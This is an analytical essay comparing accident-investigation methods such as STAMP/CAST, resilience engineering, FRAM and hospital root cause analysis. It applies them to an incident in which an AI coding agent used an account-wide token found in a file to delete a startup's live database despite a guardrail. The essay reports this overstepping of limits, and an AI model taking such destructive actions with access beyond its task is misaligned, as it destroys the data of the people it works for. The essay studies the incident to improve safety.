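| PocketOS | Decide which tokens the agent could reach | Left a powerful token in a readable file | Crane thought the token was for web domains | How the token came to be there, and whether anyone reviewed stored tokens |
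| Cursor | Stop the agent from running destructive commands | Its guardrail let the request through | Unknown | What the guardrail checks, and what Cursor learned from earlier cases |
| Railway | Make the API's powers clear and its mistakes recoverable | Deleted at once and, according to Crane, gave no warning of the token's reach | Regarded immediate deletion as documented behaviour | Whether the loss on 13 April reached the API's designers |
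| Anthropic | Train the model to act safely when a task gets stuck | Unknown | Unknown | How it tested for this, and what Cursor tells it about failures |

The published accounts disagree about where the agent was working. Crane places the task in staging. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says that PocketOS had the agent working on its live systems and had not confined it to a test copy. Both descriptions may be right. PocketOS's staff could think of staging as separate from live infrastructure, but the agent could read a token covering the whole account, so the two environments were not separate for it.

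**Coordination and feedback.** In the table, at least two controllers misunderstood the same system. The agent mistook live data for test data, if its later explanation is right, and Crane mistook a master key for a limited one. Railway's chief executive may have been a third, since he was surprised by something that one of his employees had explained to a customer after the loss on 13 April. He may have meant something narrower than the deletion itself, and somebody would have to ask him. If he did mean the deletion, information that Railway already had did not reach him.

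Each of these mistakes stems from poor feedback. The API did not show the agent which environment the volume belonged to. Crane had no indication of what his token could do. The complaint of 13 April apparently led to no changes. According to Railway, the customer's backups looked unavailable but were not. The control table lists some of these facts in separate rows with separate owners, so they look unrelated.

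CAST also requires the investigator to look at change over time. Leveson observes that most accidents follow a change that undermines an assumption behind the original design, as the new catalyst did at Moerdijk. Railway's choice to offer an undo window only in the dashboard may once have been reasonable, since a person clicking through a dashboard can slip, while a programmer writing a deletion script for the API has time to test it. An agent also uses the API but can still make a hasty mistake. Leveson proposes detecting such changes with indicators based on the design's assumptions. For Railway, one might be the share of API deletions that come from agents. Without a history of how PocketOS worked, it is impossible to tell whether the company drifted in Rasmussen's sense, with tokens piling up in files because it saved everyone time.

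Several recommendations from a systemic analysis would repeat the control table. Others would not appear there, such as passing every customer's report of lost data to the people who design the API, or having Cursor tell Anthropic when its guardrails miss a destructive command. The analysis also makes the agent's choice part of the investigation, whereas the control table left it in a last row unconnected to the rest. It raises questions about that choice but doesn't answer them. At Moerdijk an investigator could have interviewed the operators. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to read its trace, which nobody has published.

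Leveson cites Rasmussen's observation that it is hard to continue tracing causes backwards "through" a human being, which explains why investigators so often stop at the operator. An AI agent is at least as hard to trace through. A writer who blames a rogue AI stops at the agent, and one who blames access controls skips over it without explaining why it acted as it did.

### Does the method decide the answer?

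The causes in a report depend partly on the manual the investigator used. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compares eight accident investigation manuals on their assumptions about how accidents happen, the kinds of factor they cover and the steps they prescribe. All eight use what the paper calls complex linear models, which work much like Reason's Swiss cheese model. The paper concludes that the causes an investigation finds reflect the model's assumptions, and that those causes then typically become specific problems to fix. Because the study examined manuals rather than investigators at work, it is better evidence of where investigators are told to look than of what they would have found with a different manual.

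The same criticism applies to STAMP, which an article from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, includes among the predefined models that shape an inquiry without the investigator noticing. An investigator who looks for missing feedback will find it, as the PocketOS analysis did four times.

A fairer test is to run several methods on one accident. *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) does this with a train derailment at Grayrigg, in north-west England. On 23 February 2007, an express train ran over a set of points (movable rails that switch trains between tracks) with parts that had worked loose and broken. One passenger died and 30 people were seriously hurt. Five days earlier, the local track manager had forgotten to do an inspection that should have found the damage, but staff recorded it as done.

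They used AcciMap, STAMP and a version of the Swiss cheese model that Australia's transport accident investigators had developed for their own work. All three analyses got well past the forgotten inspection:

| Method | What the analysis brought out | What it left thin | Reliability, in the researchers' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Swiss cheese model | Many weak risk controls, several of them linked to how Network Rail managed maintenance | Missing feedback to managers, and the context of their decisions | Moderate |
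| AcciMap | Five actions by staff, including the re-use of old fasteners, traced up to management decisions such as limits on track access | National government, on which the source report had nothing | Low |
| STAMP, using CAST | Who was responsible for what, and missing information: the signalling system could not detect the failed points | Change over the years, again for lack of evidence | Moderate |

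Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model is still usable and that the systemic methods evolved from it rather than replacing it. This counts against the stronger claims for STAMP. A barrier-based method can cover management if it has a level for management and the investigator fills it in. STAMP's advantage was that its steps require the analyst to ask about goals, feedback and context, which users of the other two methods might not think of.

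The test was limited, though, because each analysis drew on the same official report, whose investigators had already looked at Network Rail's management and the regulator. An analyst working from a thin report or a company blog post would have much less information. The researchers also skipped CAST's final stage, the recommendations, so their study doesn't show whether STAMP would have led to different repairs.

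The study also does not measure how far analysts agree. Underwood did two of the analyses and Waterson the third, then each reviewed the other's work and they discussed any differences until they agreed. They took this procedure from Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter's 2012 comparison of AcciMap and STAMP with HFACS, a classification scheme that applies the Swiss cheese model. Seeking consensus is a sensible way to produce one good analysis, but it removes the disagreements that would show whether another pair of analysts would have reached the same result. The researchers based the reliability ratings in the table on their own judgment, without a formal test. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) set out to measure agreement both between analysts and within one analyst's repeated work. It noted that little was known about the methods' reliability despite their growing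 popularity.

The drawbacks are clearer. The STAMP analysis of Grayrigg took about twice as long as either of the others because it had more steps and needed more information about the organisation. Its findings filled several documents, mostly text, while each of the other methods produced a single chart that a manager could take in. All three methods required learning a good deal of theory, and STAMP and the Australian model also used a lot of jargon. A European exercise on chemical accidents gives some sense of the effort involved. The Joint Research Centre (2018), the European Commission's science service, reported that six of the 11 volunteer teams that signed up to try out analysis methods finished.

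Wood's *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise Workshop* describes how one of those teams analysed the 2005 explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in England. The team used a simple sequencing method to establish the order of events, a barrier-based method together with AcciMap to find the direct causes, and CAST, again with AcciMap, only for the indirect causes. A software company could make a similar compromise after an agent incident by starting with the timeline and the control table, and doing the more laborious analysis only when they leave something important unexplained.

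### Looking for the hazard beforehand

Engineers can also use STAMP before anything goes wrong, through a method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). The analyst defines the losses to avoid, draws the control structure, lists the commands that could be unsafe and works out how each might come about. For Railway's API, one entry might read "deletes a volume when the caller believes it is a test copy". The analyst could identify this hazard without a previous accident or a checklist that includes "undo".

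The best comparison Leveson knows of concerns a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP, a standard study in which engineers go through a design and ask what would happen if each condition deviated, for example if a pipe had no flow. The team produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because nobody had specified that a certain gas valve must close when another unit shut down. A separate team, with less than half as many members and less than half the time, then applied STPA to the original design information without knowing about the fire. It identified both the causes and the repairs.

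That is an impressive result for STPA, but it comes from one plant, and Leveson, who reports it, invented the method. The choice of case also favoured STPA, because HAZOP had already missed the fault and so could not do better than STPA at finding it, which mattered most. A stronger test would include plants where HAZOP had found a fault, to see whether STPA found it too.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to the most advanced AI systems. The companies that build them had all published safety frameworks setting out how capable a model may become before it needs stronger protections, but none described in detail a structured way of identifying hazards. Mylius found that STPA can identify causal factors that an unstructured analysis may miss, and recommends it as a check on existing measures such as capability thresholds, model evaluations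 and emergency procedures. He also thinks its fixed steps would let language models do more of the work, which could reduce the effort that counted against STAMP at Grayrigg. Because the comparison is with unstructured analysis, the study doesn't establish that STPA would outperform a careful engineer with a good list of controls. It also doesn't establish that STPA would explain an incident after the event.

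### If everyone contributed, who has to act?

If four companies all contributed to the loss of PocketOS's data, each can blame the other three. Managers who prefer a short list of failed controls often worry about this, and some of Leveson's own statements add to the worry because a company could quote them to justify doing nothing. She writes that every accident has the same root cause: a control structure that was inadequate to prevent it. She also holds that blame belongs in court and gets in the way of learning.

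In practice the method demands more than that, because the investigator has to write down what each controller was responsible for, what authority it had and how anyone would know whether it had done its job. If it proved true that Railway's API designers never heard about the first deletion, that finding would identify who needs the information and imply who has to pass it on. *Learning from Incidents in Socio-Technical Systems*, which applies CAST to a railway accident, treats recommendations as unfinished until somebody has assigned responsibility for them, checked that the work was done and set up feedback on whether it strengthened the controls. Many checklist post-mortems stop after assigning responsibility. Other methods can also produce long lists of actions, as the fertiliser plant's HAZOP did with its 436.

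The objection still partly holds when the controllers belong to different organisations. At Grayrigg and Moerdijk, a public investigation body had examined several organisations and published its findings. Nobody had that role for PocketOS. Crane could ask Cursor why its guardrail failed and Anthropic how it had tested the model, but as a customer he could not make either answer, and without those answers two rows of the CAST table stay mostly blank. The control table has the same blanks, but Railway was still able to make repairs in its own rows.

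## What does resilience engineering add, and how good is its evidence?

The control table and the CAST analysis both start from the deletion of PocketOS's data and work backwards. A resilience engineer would start with ordinary days, when coding agents do similar jobs and delete nothing important. Resilience engineers hold that nobody can explain why work went badly without knowing how it usually goes well.

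### Ordinary work

Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) wrote a hospital counterpart to EUROCONTROL's white paper on Safety-I and Safety-II, under the same title. It defines Safety-II as a system's ability to work as required under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, a Safety-I investigator studies the failure, and a Safety-II investigator also studies the other 9,999 attempts. Counting successes adds nothing as a measurement, because a 5 per cent failure rate already implies a 95 per cent success rate. The new part of Safety-II is its claim about causes, which the example of the nurses and their scanner illustrated earlier. An investigator who looks only at failures may mistake a normal habit, such as the nurses' workaround, for a malfunction.

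People have to adjust because "work as done" differs from "work as imagined", which is work as procedures describe it and managers picture it. Some guidelines on common complaints such as headache or asthma run to more than fifty pages, and an emergency doctor who read and applied every page for every patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Some public health systems technically have more than 2,000 policies in force.

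Hollnagel calls the underlying choice the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Checking takes time, so people check as much as the situation seems to need. A developer who studied every command before letting an agent run it would lose much of the time the agent saves, but one who only glanced at commands before approving them would eventually approve a disastrous one. The idea can be made to fit any accident or delay, because an investigator can always say afterwards that somebody checked too little or too much. It becomes informative when the investigator finds out how much checking was usual and why people thought it was enough.

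Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, give examples from operating theatres. When one hospital introduced a computerised patient monitor for heart surgery, researchers recorded which menu options the doctors used over the first three months. The doctors ignored a large part of the menu and kept to a few familiar routes. They also set up the device in advance so they would not have to touch it at the busiest moments. Because these workarounds usually worked, they hid the device's faults from its designers. In a separate study of six months of incidents in one medical service, the institution's reviews concentrated on the staff involved and rarely considered the design of awkward computer systems, even when those systems had played a part.

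### Why an action made sense at the time

In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker tells investigators to find out how people's actions made sense to them in the circumstances. Woods and colleagues call the underlying idea "local rationality", meaning that people act reasonably given what they know, what they are paying attention to and which of their goals conflict.

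One of Dekker's cases is a VIP jet that pitched violently during its descent, killing seven passengers who were not wearing seatbelts. The pilots had ignored a warning light and had not switched on the seatbelt sign at the start of the descent, although the procedures recommended it. Prosecutors charged them. A control table would show two bypassed controls, but Dekker adds that the light had been on for months while the aircraft flew normally. No checklist told the pilots what to do about it, and the correct response, slowing to below 260 knots, was not in any manual. The cabin's layout encouraged passengers to move around and hold meetings, and the pilots were usually flying their own employer. This doesn't justify ignoring a warning light, but replacing the pilots would have left the next crew with the same light and no instructions.

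Dekker's rule of thumb is that an explanation relying on negligence or complacency is probably unfinished. Cook makes a similar point in *How Complex Systems Fail*, where he says that every action by people doing hazardous work is a gamble, but that observers seldom recognise it as one unless it fails.

The danger is that a sympathetic investigator can find a context in which almost any action makes sense. Woods and colleagues accept that some actions are plainly wrong, and suggest checking by asking what similar practitioners would have thought or done in the same situation. They also warn against replacing "operator error" with "designer error", because designers have deadlines and incomplete information too. It is unsettled whether local rationality carries over from people to a model, but an investigator who applied it to PocketOS would at least examine what the agent had read before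 it deleted the volume.

### Knowing how the story ends

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports three experiments that established the idea.

In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read an extra sentence giving one of four possible outcomes as fact, so three of those groups received a false ending. Everybody then estimated how likely each outcome had been. For one group of students who read about the war, the average estimates were:

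| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Their beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. For example, students read that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. An investigator rereading a log after a deletion is in much the same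 position, because they already know the outcome.

Some of this could be sensible learning, since an outcome can be evidence about what was likely. The other two experiments weaken that explanation. In one, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, but their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the other, 94 students guessed the answers of people who had not known the outcome, and those who had read an ending themselves overestimated by 8.7 points. This task is the closest to a post-mortem, in which an investigator judges what somebody else could have foreseen.

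FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff's hindsight bias study, under the entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a moderate effect, with a standardised difference of 0.60. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025, who also looked at depressive symptoms, did not find the effect. Woods and colleagues called the bias "robust" in 1994, which now seems somewhat too confident for Fischhoff's original task.

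Experiments on outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result, bear more directly on post-mortems. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave 191 Dutch doctors descriptions of patients' treatment that differed only in their endings. In a case of abdominal pain, 88 per cent rated the care adequate when the patient did well, 84 per cent when they read no ending, and 44 per cent when the patient did badly. In a trauma case the figures were 43, 31 and 9 per cent. The ending made no difference in a headache case chosen as an example of excellent care, so very good work may be partly protected from this bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors rated the same diagnostic decisions an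 average of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one.

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to help. According to Woods and colleagues, the most successful remedy is to have people explain how each of the other possible outcomes could have happened. Before filling in a control table for PocketOS, an investigator could write an account of the same Friday in which the agent stops and asks for help. In that account, the access token in the unrelated file would be an untidy detail that nobody noticed. The exercise would make it harder to claim that the danger was obvious, though it would not show that leaving the token there was safe. A gap that an auditor recorded before the incident is better evidence of what people could have known than one an investigator noticed afterwards.

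### Mapping variation with FRAM

Hollnagel's method for studying everyday work is FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. The analyst lists the functions in a piece of work, meaning the things that people or machines do, and describes each under six headings. For the agent's task at PocketOS, an entry might look like this:

| Aspect | Question | "Repair the credentials in staging" |
|---|---|---|
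| Input | What starts it? | The agent meets mismatched credentials |
| Output | What does it produce? | A working test environment |
| Precondition | What must be true first? | The agent knows which environment it is changing |
| Resource | What does it use? | Files, access tokens and Railway's API |
| Control | What guides or limits it? | The user's instructions, Cursor's rules and guardrails |
| Time | What time pressure or limits apply? | Unknown |

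The analyst next asks how each function's output normally varies. It might come late, for example, or be only roughly right. The analyst then links the functions, since the output of one is often a resource or precondition for another, and looks for places where several ordinary variations could reinforce one another, which Hollnagel calls "resonance". Finally, the analyst proposes ways to monitor or dampen the variation.

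At PocketOS, the token came from a separate function, managing web domains. Crane meant it only for that work, but the agent could also use it as a resource for repairing staging. A FRAM diagram would show this unintended link between the two functions. Leaving a token in a file and guessing instead of checking are both common shortcuts, but together they did far more damage than either would usually do alone.

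FRAM doesn't estimate how likely such a combination is. The map also depends on the analyst's knowledge of normal work, which takes interviews and observation. An outsider can reconstruct the links at PocketOS from published accounts but has to guess which variations were ordinary.

### Three questions about PocketOS

**How often do agents with the same access succeed?** Suppose Cursor's logs showed that agents had used a token they found in 1,000 earlier tasks and had deleted something important in one of them. Using found tokens would then be a habit that nearly always worked, and the PocketOS deletion would be one of its rare failures. If agents had almost never used found tokens before, the deletion would be an anomaly, and resilience engineering would be less useful for explaining it. Crane's account lists other failures by Cursor's agent, but calculating a failure rate also requires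 the total number of tasks. Even a high success rate would not settle whether the access was acceptable. At one loss per 1,000 such tasks, a company running 50 a day could expect to lose something important about every 20 days.

Broad access spares developers interruptions. An agent that stops whenever a credential fails needs a developer's help to continue. If that happens often, the developer may give it a more powerful token at the start, much as the nurses in the earlier example learned to avoid their scanner. This suggests comparing controls that all pass the counterfactual test by how much each would disrupt work on a day when nothing goes wrong. Restricting a domain token to domain changes would disrupt PocketOS's work very little, as would adding an undo window. A confirmation prompt takes some attention every time, and someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests may not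 read the next one. The school's warning about constraining people's work therefore applies much more strongly to confirmation prompts than to the other two controls.

Woods and colleagues consider detecting and recovering from errors as important as preventing them. In ordinary software work, a colleague may notice a wrong command, or the person who wrote it may reconsider. According to the OECD entry, the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which left no realistic chance for either. If PocketOS had been relying on people to notice an agent's mistakes, it was protected only against slow or reversible ones. This is a strong argument for the undo window, though Railway arrived at that measure more directly.

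### Does it make anything safer?

Experiments support resilience engineering's claims about hindsight, and observation supports its claims about how people actually do their work. There is much less evidence on whether organisations that adopt its methods have fewer accidents.

*Resilient Health Care* (Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues, 2020) set out to review how researchers define resilience in health care, how they study it and which factors help it develop. Its aims did not include measuring whether fewer patients come to harm. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* searched eight databases in February 2023 for tools that help staff learn from successful work. It included commentaries as well as empirical studies, and papers describing how a tool was developed as well as papers evaluating one, but excluded papers mainly about FRAM. A hospital could use such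 reviews to choose something to try, but it would need trials or careful before-and-after comparisons to know whether its choice had reduced harm.

Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite argue that decades of conventional effort have improved patient safety only at a "glacially slow" pace. Slow progress is a reason to try another approach, but it doesn't show that Safety-II would do better. They also say that patients and treatments have become more complex while the rate of harm has stayed roughly stable, so conventional methods may have achieved more than the rate reflects.

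One of Cook's claims fits software poorly. He writes that an identical accident is already extremely unlikely because the mixture of hidden faults keeps changing, so remedies aimed at the last step do little. Yet two Railway customers lost volumes through the same API, with no undo, eleven days apart. A hospital ward's staff, patients and equipment change daily, but a software interface can expose thousands of customers to the same fault until someone fixes it. Cook also warns that added defences make a system more complex and create new ways to fail, which is more persuasive for an elaborate approval process than for a 48-hour delay.

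### Leveson's objection

Leveson's 2020 paper calls Hollnagel's Safety-I a straw man. She writes that in 40 years of safety engineering she never met an engineer who thought designers could foresee everything, and that nobody who believed that would bother with a risk assessment. She accuses Hollnagel of confusing workplace safety with the safety of engineered products, and of giving almost no examples or citations for the beliefs he attributes to engineers. She finds it puzzling that he spends 200 pages attacking current practice and then recommends continuing it alongside Safety-II.

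Her most serious charge is that Safety-II is "a giant step backward". In her view, it relies almost entirely on operators' flexibility, as have industries with many accidents, which usually blamed the operators afterwards. She values resilience but thinks engineers must build it into the whole system.

The hospital white paper appeared five years earlier and already contains partial replies to Leveson's criticism. It criticizes the simple cause-and-effect models that health care borrowed from industry. It accepts that well-engineered systems such as aviation need only small adjustments, and it recommends combining the two approaches. On this reading, Leveson mistakes the paper's position for an inconsistency, though the paper's harsher passages make that position easy to miss.

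Dekker's cases also partly answer the charge that nobody thinks in Safety-I terms. In one, a Boeing 747 crashed trying to take off in bad weather from a runway that was under construction but still had the markings and lights of a working one. Pilots had complained about the layout for years. The head of the country's aviation administration said the signs and lights met international requirements and human error had clearly led to the disaster. Leveson allows that a few unsophisticated organisations may work this way. The Tech Jack Solutions bulletin, which gives four catalogue entries as a root cause, suggests that parts of the software industry are closer to Hollnagel's description than aerospace is.

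Each side also classes the other's method as old-fashioned. Leveson discusses FRAM under linear chain-of-events models, next to Swiss cheese, while the white paper lists STAMP among models used to reason backwards from an accident to its causes. For an organisation using AI agents, the practical disagreement is over whether to trust an agent's improvisation or limits on what it can do. Leveson's argument is strong, because a company that relies on an agent to improvise safely has no protection when the agent improvises badly. Resilience engineers can reply that limits in an API cover only the situations somebody anticipated, and that someone or something still has to deal with the rest.

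### Agents on call

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call to respond when something breaks. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) considers a proposal by the software developer Boris Tane to give agents that job and have them call a person only when they are stuck. Tane has founded a company based on the idea.

Hochstein treats an agent on call as a form of automatic control, since its job is to keep a system healthy. He cites Ashby's law, which holds that a controller must be more complex to handle more kinds of situations. Agents may be complex enough to handle a great many, and he expects them to fix many incidents. But the same complexity makes them hard for people to predict. He worries about an incident that agents cannot fix but keep trying to, making things worse with each attempt. The engineers who eventually join would have to understand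 the original fault and the effects of every failed repair, possibly while the agents are still making changes.

Older work in the field supports parts of this forecast. The white paper quotes Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Cook adds that people need direct experience of failure to recognise danger. If agents handle routine incidents, the engineers called to the worst ones will have had less practice.

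Hochstein's point about predictability undermines resilience engineering's assumption that people can guess one another's next step. Hollnagel's 2017 slides compare work to moving through a crowd, where everybody adjusts to what others are doing and are about to do. After watching a talk by OpenAI about a security incident, Hochstein concluded that agents can pursue a goal in ways no colleague would expect, and he thinks more capable models will be harder to reason about. If so, an engineer would find it difficult to adjust to an agent even if it were adapting skilfully.

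This is a forecast, and Hochstein doesn't estimate how often such incidents will happen. His comparisons, the Air France 447 and Boeing 737 MAX crashes, involved much simpler automation. A company could test part of the argument by staging a fault that its agent cannot repair and counting the changes the agent makes before calling someone. After a real incident, investigators would also need records of the agent's earlier successes to tell whether its repeated attempts were a new fault or the same persistence that had fixed earlier problems.

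## What did hospitals learn from root cause analysis?

Hospitals have used root cause analysis for about thirty years, long enough for researchers to study its results. The method is supposed to lead investigators from the failed control to the reasons it failed. Its record in medicine is a useful guide for a company that investigates an agent incident in good faith but on a deadline, with staff who have other jobs.

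### How a hospital does it

RCA began in engineering and manufacturing. It entered American medicine through the Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredits hospitals and adopted a policy on "sentinel events" in 1996. Liepelt and Kirchhoff's *Hospital managers’ experiences of conducting a root cause analysis* (2025) defines these as safety events that cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. The name reflects the idea that one such event may warn of others. The Joint Commission made RCA compulsory in 1995, according to Paradiso's *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (2022), or in 1997, according to Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues' *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017). Hong Kong's public hospitals have had to use RCA since 2007, and Norway published national guidelines for it in 2016.

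The Norwegian guidelines divide the work into eight steps. A senior manager, the "process owner", starts the investigation and sets its scope. A team then collects facts, reconstructs the sequence of events, looks for underlying causes, proposes actions and writes a report. The process owner decides which actions to take and follows them up. *Team experiences of the root cause analysis process after a sentinel event* (Liepelt, Sundal and Kirchhoff, 2023) reports interviews with one such team, which investigated the unexpected death of a child during birth. Three of its six members came from the hospital's quality department and three were doctors with relevant expertise. The team found it hard to stay neutral and to fit the work around their other duties. The police were also investigating, and one interviewee said this damaged trust with the staff whose help the team needed.

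A common tool is the "5 whys", in which the team asks why something happened, then why *that* happened, and so on until it reaches a cause worth fixing. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, points out that the World Health Organization, the English health service and the Joint Commission all promote the technique, but its popularity does not come from evidence that it works. The technique also encourages the investigator to follow a single chain of causes, which was Leveson's complaint about explanations of the Cali crash.

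*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) uses a case from a large hospital to show how a competent-looking RCA can go wrong. A patient having routine cataract surgery received the wrong artificial lens. Staff noticed promptly and repeated the operation safely. The RCA found that the surgeon had brought one lens into the room and an assistant had brought another, the wrong one, and that the double-check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing the surgeon's personal responsibility for selecting the lens, trained staff, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, this time one the surgeon had picked.

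The RCA had identified the second lens as a cause, but none of those four actions would have kept a second lens out of the room.

### Strong and weak repairs

Safety specialists can grade such action plans with the action hierarchy, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001 from a ranking that factories use to protect workers. An action ranks higher the less it depends on people remembering to do the right thing. The hierarchy is the central tool of *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, 2015 guidance from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit. The guidance renames the method "Root Cause Analysis and Action", or RCA squared, because analysis alone does not protect anyone.

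The hospital examples below come from the guidance. The PocketOS counterparts are an interpretation.

| Tier | Hospital example | Rough counterpart at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubing that physically cannot connect to the wrong device | A token that cannot delete volumes |
| Intermediate | A computer alert when two drugs interact | A warning from the API that a volume holds live data |
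| Weaker | A memo reminding staff to check drip sites every two hours | A rule in the agent's prompt against destructive commands |

Some of the distinctions are subtle. If two nurses calculate a risky dose independently, the action is intermediate, but if one calculates and the other reviews the result, it is weak, presumably because a reviewer tends to accept the first nurse's figure. By this standard, the protocol, the training and the poster in the cataract case were all weak.

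IHI accepts that weak actions are often necessary, but expects every investigation to produce at least one action from the upper two tiers. It recommends a team of four to six people, none of whom were involved in the event. The team should interview those who were, start within 72 hours and finish in 30 to 45 days. One named person, never a committee, should be responsible for each action. Every action needs a measure. A process measure shows whether people did what they agreed to, for example whether staff used hand gel in 95 of 100 observed encounters. An outcome measure shows whether the action helped, such as whether infections that staff pass on by contact fell by 20 per cent.

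### What hospitals recommended

Kellogg and colleagues studied 302 root cause analyses that a large teaching hospital had reported to New York State over eight years. Only 106 proposed any solution. In the rest, the hospital had concluded that care met the standard and nothing needed to change. Some of those conclusions must have been right, since patients can die or suffer complications despite good care. Even so, the lack of proposals in nearly two-thirds of the analyses is at least as striking as the quality of the proposals in the others.

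In one case, a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient. The RCA team reported that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence", named human error as a factor, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at two meetings. In another sponge case, staff noticed that the count was wrong and ordered an X-ray, but the image did not cover the whole abdomen. The RCA team proposed that the surgeon and the radiologist agree on the area to image. This still relies on people, but it addresses the incomplete X-ray.

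Two later studies each covered a whole health system and graded every recommendation with a version of the action hierarchy. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, examined every RCA of a sentinel event in Victoria, Australia, during their study period. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, did the same for Hong Kong's public hospitals and also included near misses that could have caused serious harm.

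| | Kellogg and colleagues | Hibbert and colleagues | Kwok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | One hospital, New York State | 36 health services, Victoria | 43 hospitals and institutes, Hong Kong |
| Period | 2001–2008 | 2010–2015 | October 2016–September 2018 |
| RCAs | 302 | 227 | 214 |
| Recommendations | 499 | 1,137 | 760 |
| Strong | Not graded | 8% | 2% |
| Medium | Not graded | 44% | 15% |
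| Weak | Not graded | 48% | 82% |
| Commonest types | Training (20%), process change (20%) | Policy review, training | Training (61%) |

The abstract of the New York study gives 731 solutions, but its results and percentages are based on 499. In Victoria, 72 per cent of root cause analyses contained no strong recommendation. Hong Kong's 214 reports contained only 18 strong recommendations in total, so at least 196 reports had none.

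Hong Kong's results look much worse than Victoria's, but the grading may explain some of the gap. Kwok and colleagues rated reviewing or improving a policy as medium strength, whereas IHI puts a new policy in the weakest tier. They took some of their categories from the Victorian study, where policy reviews were among the most common recommendations. If the Victorian coder also rated these as medium, a stricter reading of the hierarchy would move many of them into the weak group.

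### Does the ranking suit clinical work?

The hierarchy's origin in factories is a reason to question it. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) sorted 42 safety measures using the factory ranking from which the Department of Veterans Affairs had developed its own. Teams in four British hospitals had planned the measures after looking for hazards in advance. Only one measure, replacing a mixture of devices for preventing blood clots with a single standard type, reached the upper levels. Six fell in the middle, and the other 35 were "administrative", which counts as weak in the ranking.

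The researchers argue that these categories are too crude for hospitals. "Training" can mean a lecture or a realistic simulation in which a whole team practises an emergency. The ranking also doesn't account for whether a measure fits the hazard. If staff don't know how to do a procedure, teaching them may achieve more than new equipment. Finally, the ranking leaves out the support of managers and influential doctors, which often determines whether a measure lasts.

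IHI's version already meets part of this criticism, because it places simulation-based training in the middle tier and ordinary training at the bottom. The criticism about fit is harder to answer. IHI lists bar-coding for medicines among the stronger actions, but the nurses in the earlier example worked around their scanner because it kept rejecting valid labels. The two rankings also sometimes disagree. Liberati and colleagues classed reducing noise and disturbance as administrative, while IHI treats reducing distractions as intermediate.

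Their study did not measure whether the 35 "weak" measures worked, so it shows that the hierarchy gives most clinical measures a low grade, but not that the grade is wrong. The hierarchy still seems useful for prompting hospitals to look for something better than a poster, and Liberati and colleagues also accept that use. It is a poor substitute for checking what happened after a hospital introduced a measure.

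### Did fewer patients come to harm?

A grade of "strong" or "weak" only predicts how well an action will work once it is in place, and hospitals often fail to carry out their plans. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement between 45 and 70 per cent of the actions RCAs recommend. *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis* (Bowie, Skinner and de Wet, 2013) reports a survey of staff in one Scottish health region who had trained in the method. Of the 101 who had gone on to take part in an investigation, 41 said their recommendations were generally implemented and 42 said they were partly implemented. These answers were the investigators' impressions of their own work.

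Evidence about harm itself is much scarcer. Kellogg and colleagues found that the same types of event kept happening, including 25 cases in which staff left an object inside a patient, although the hospital had done an RCA each time. They regard this as a sign that the solutions were poor, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody knows what the rate would have been without the RCAs. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 cases in eight years is roughly one per 11,000 operations. The numbers are also too small to show much. A hospital that averages three such cases a year will record one or none in about a fifth of years by chance, and managers could easily mistake that for the effect of a recent training course.

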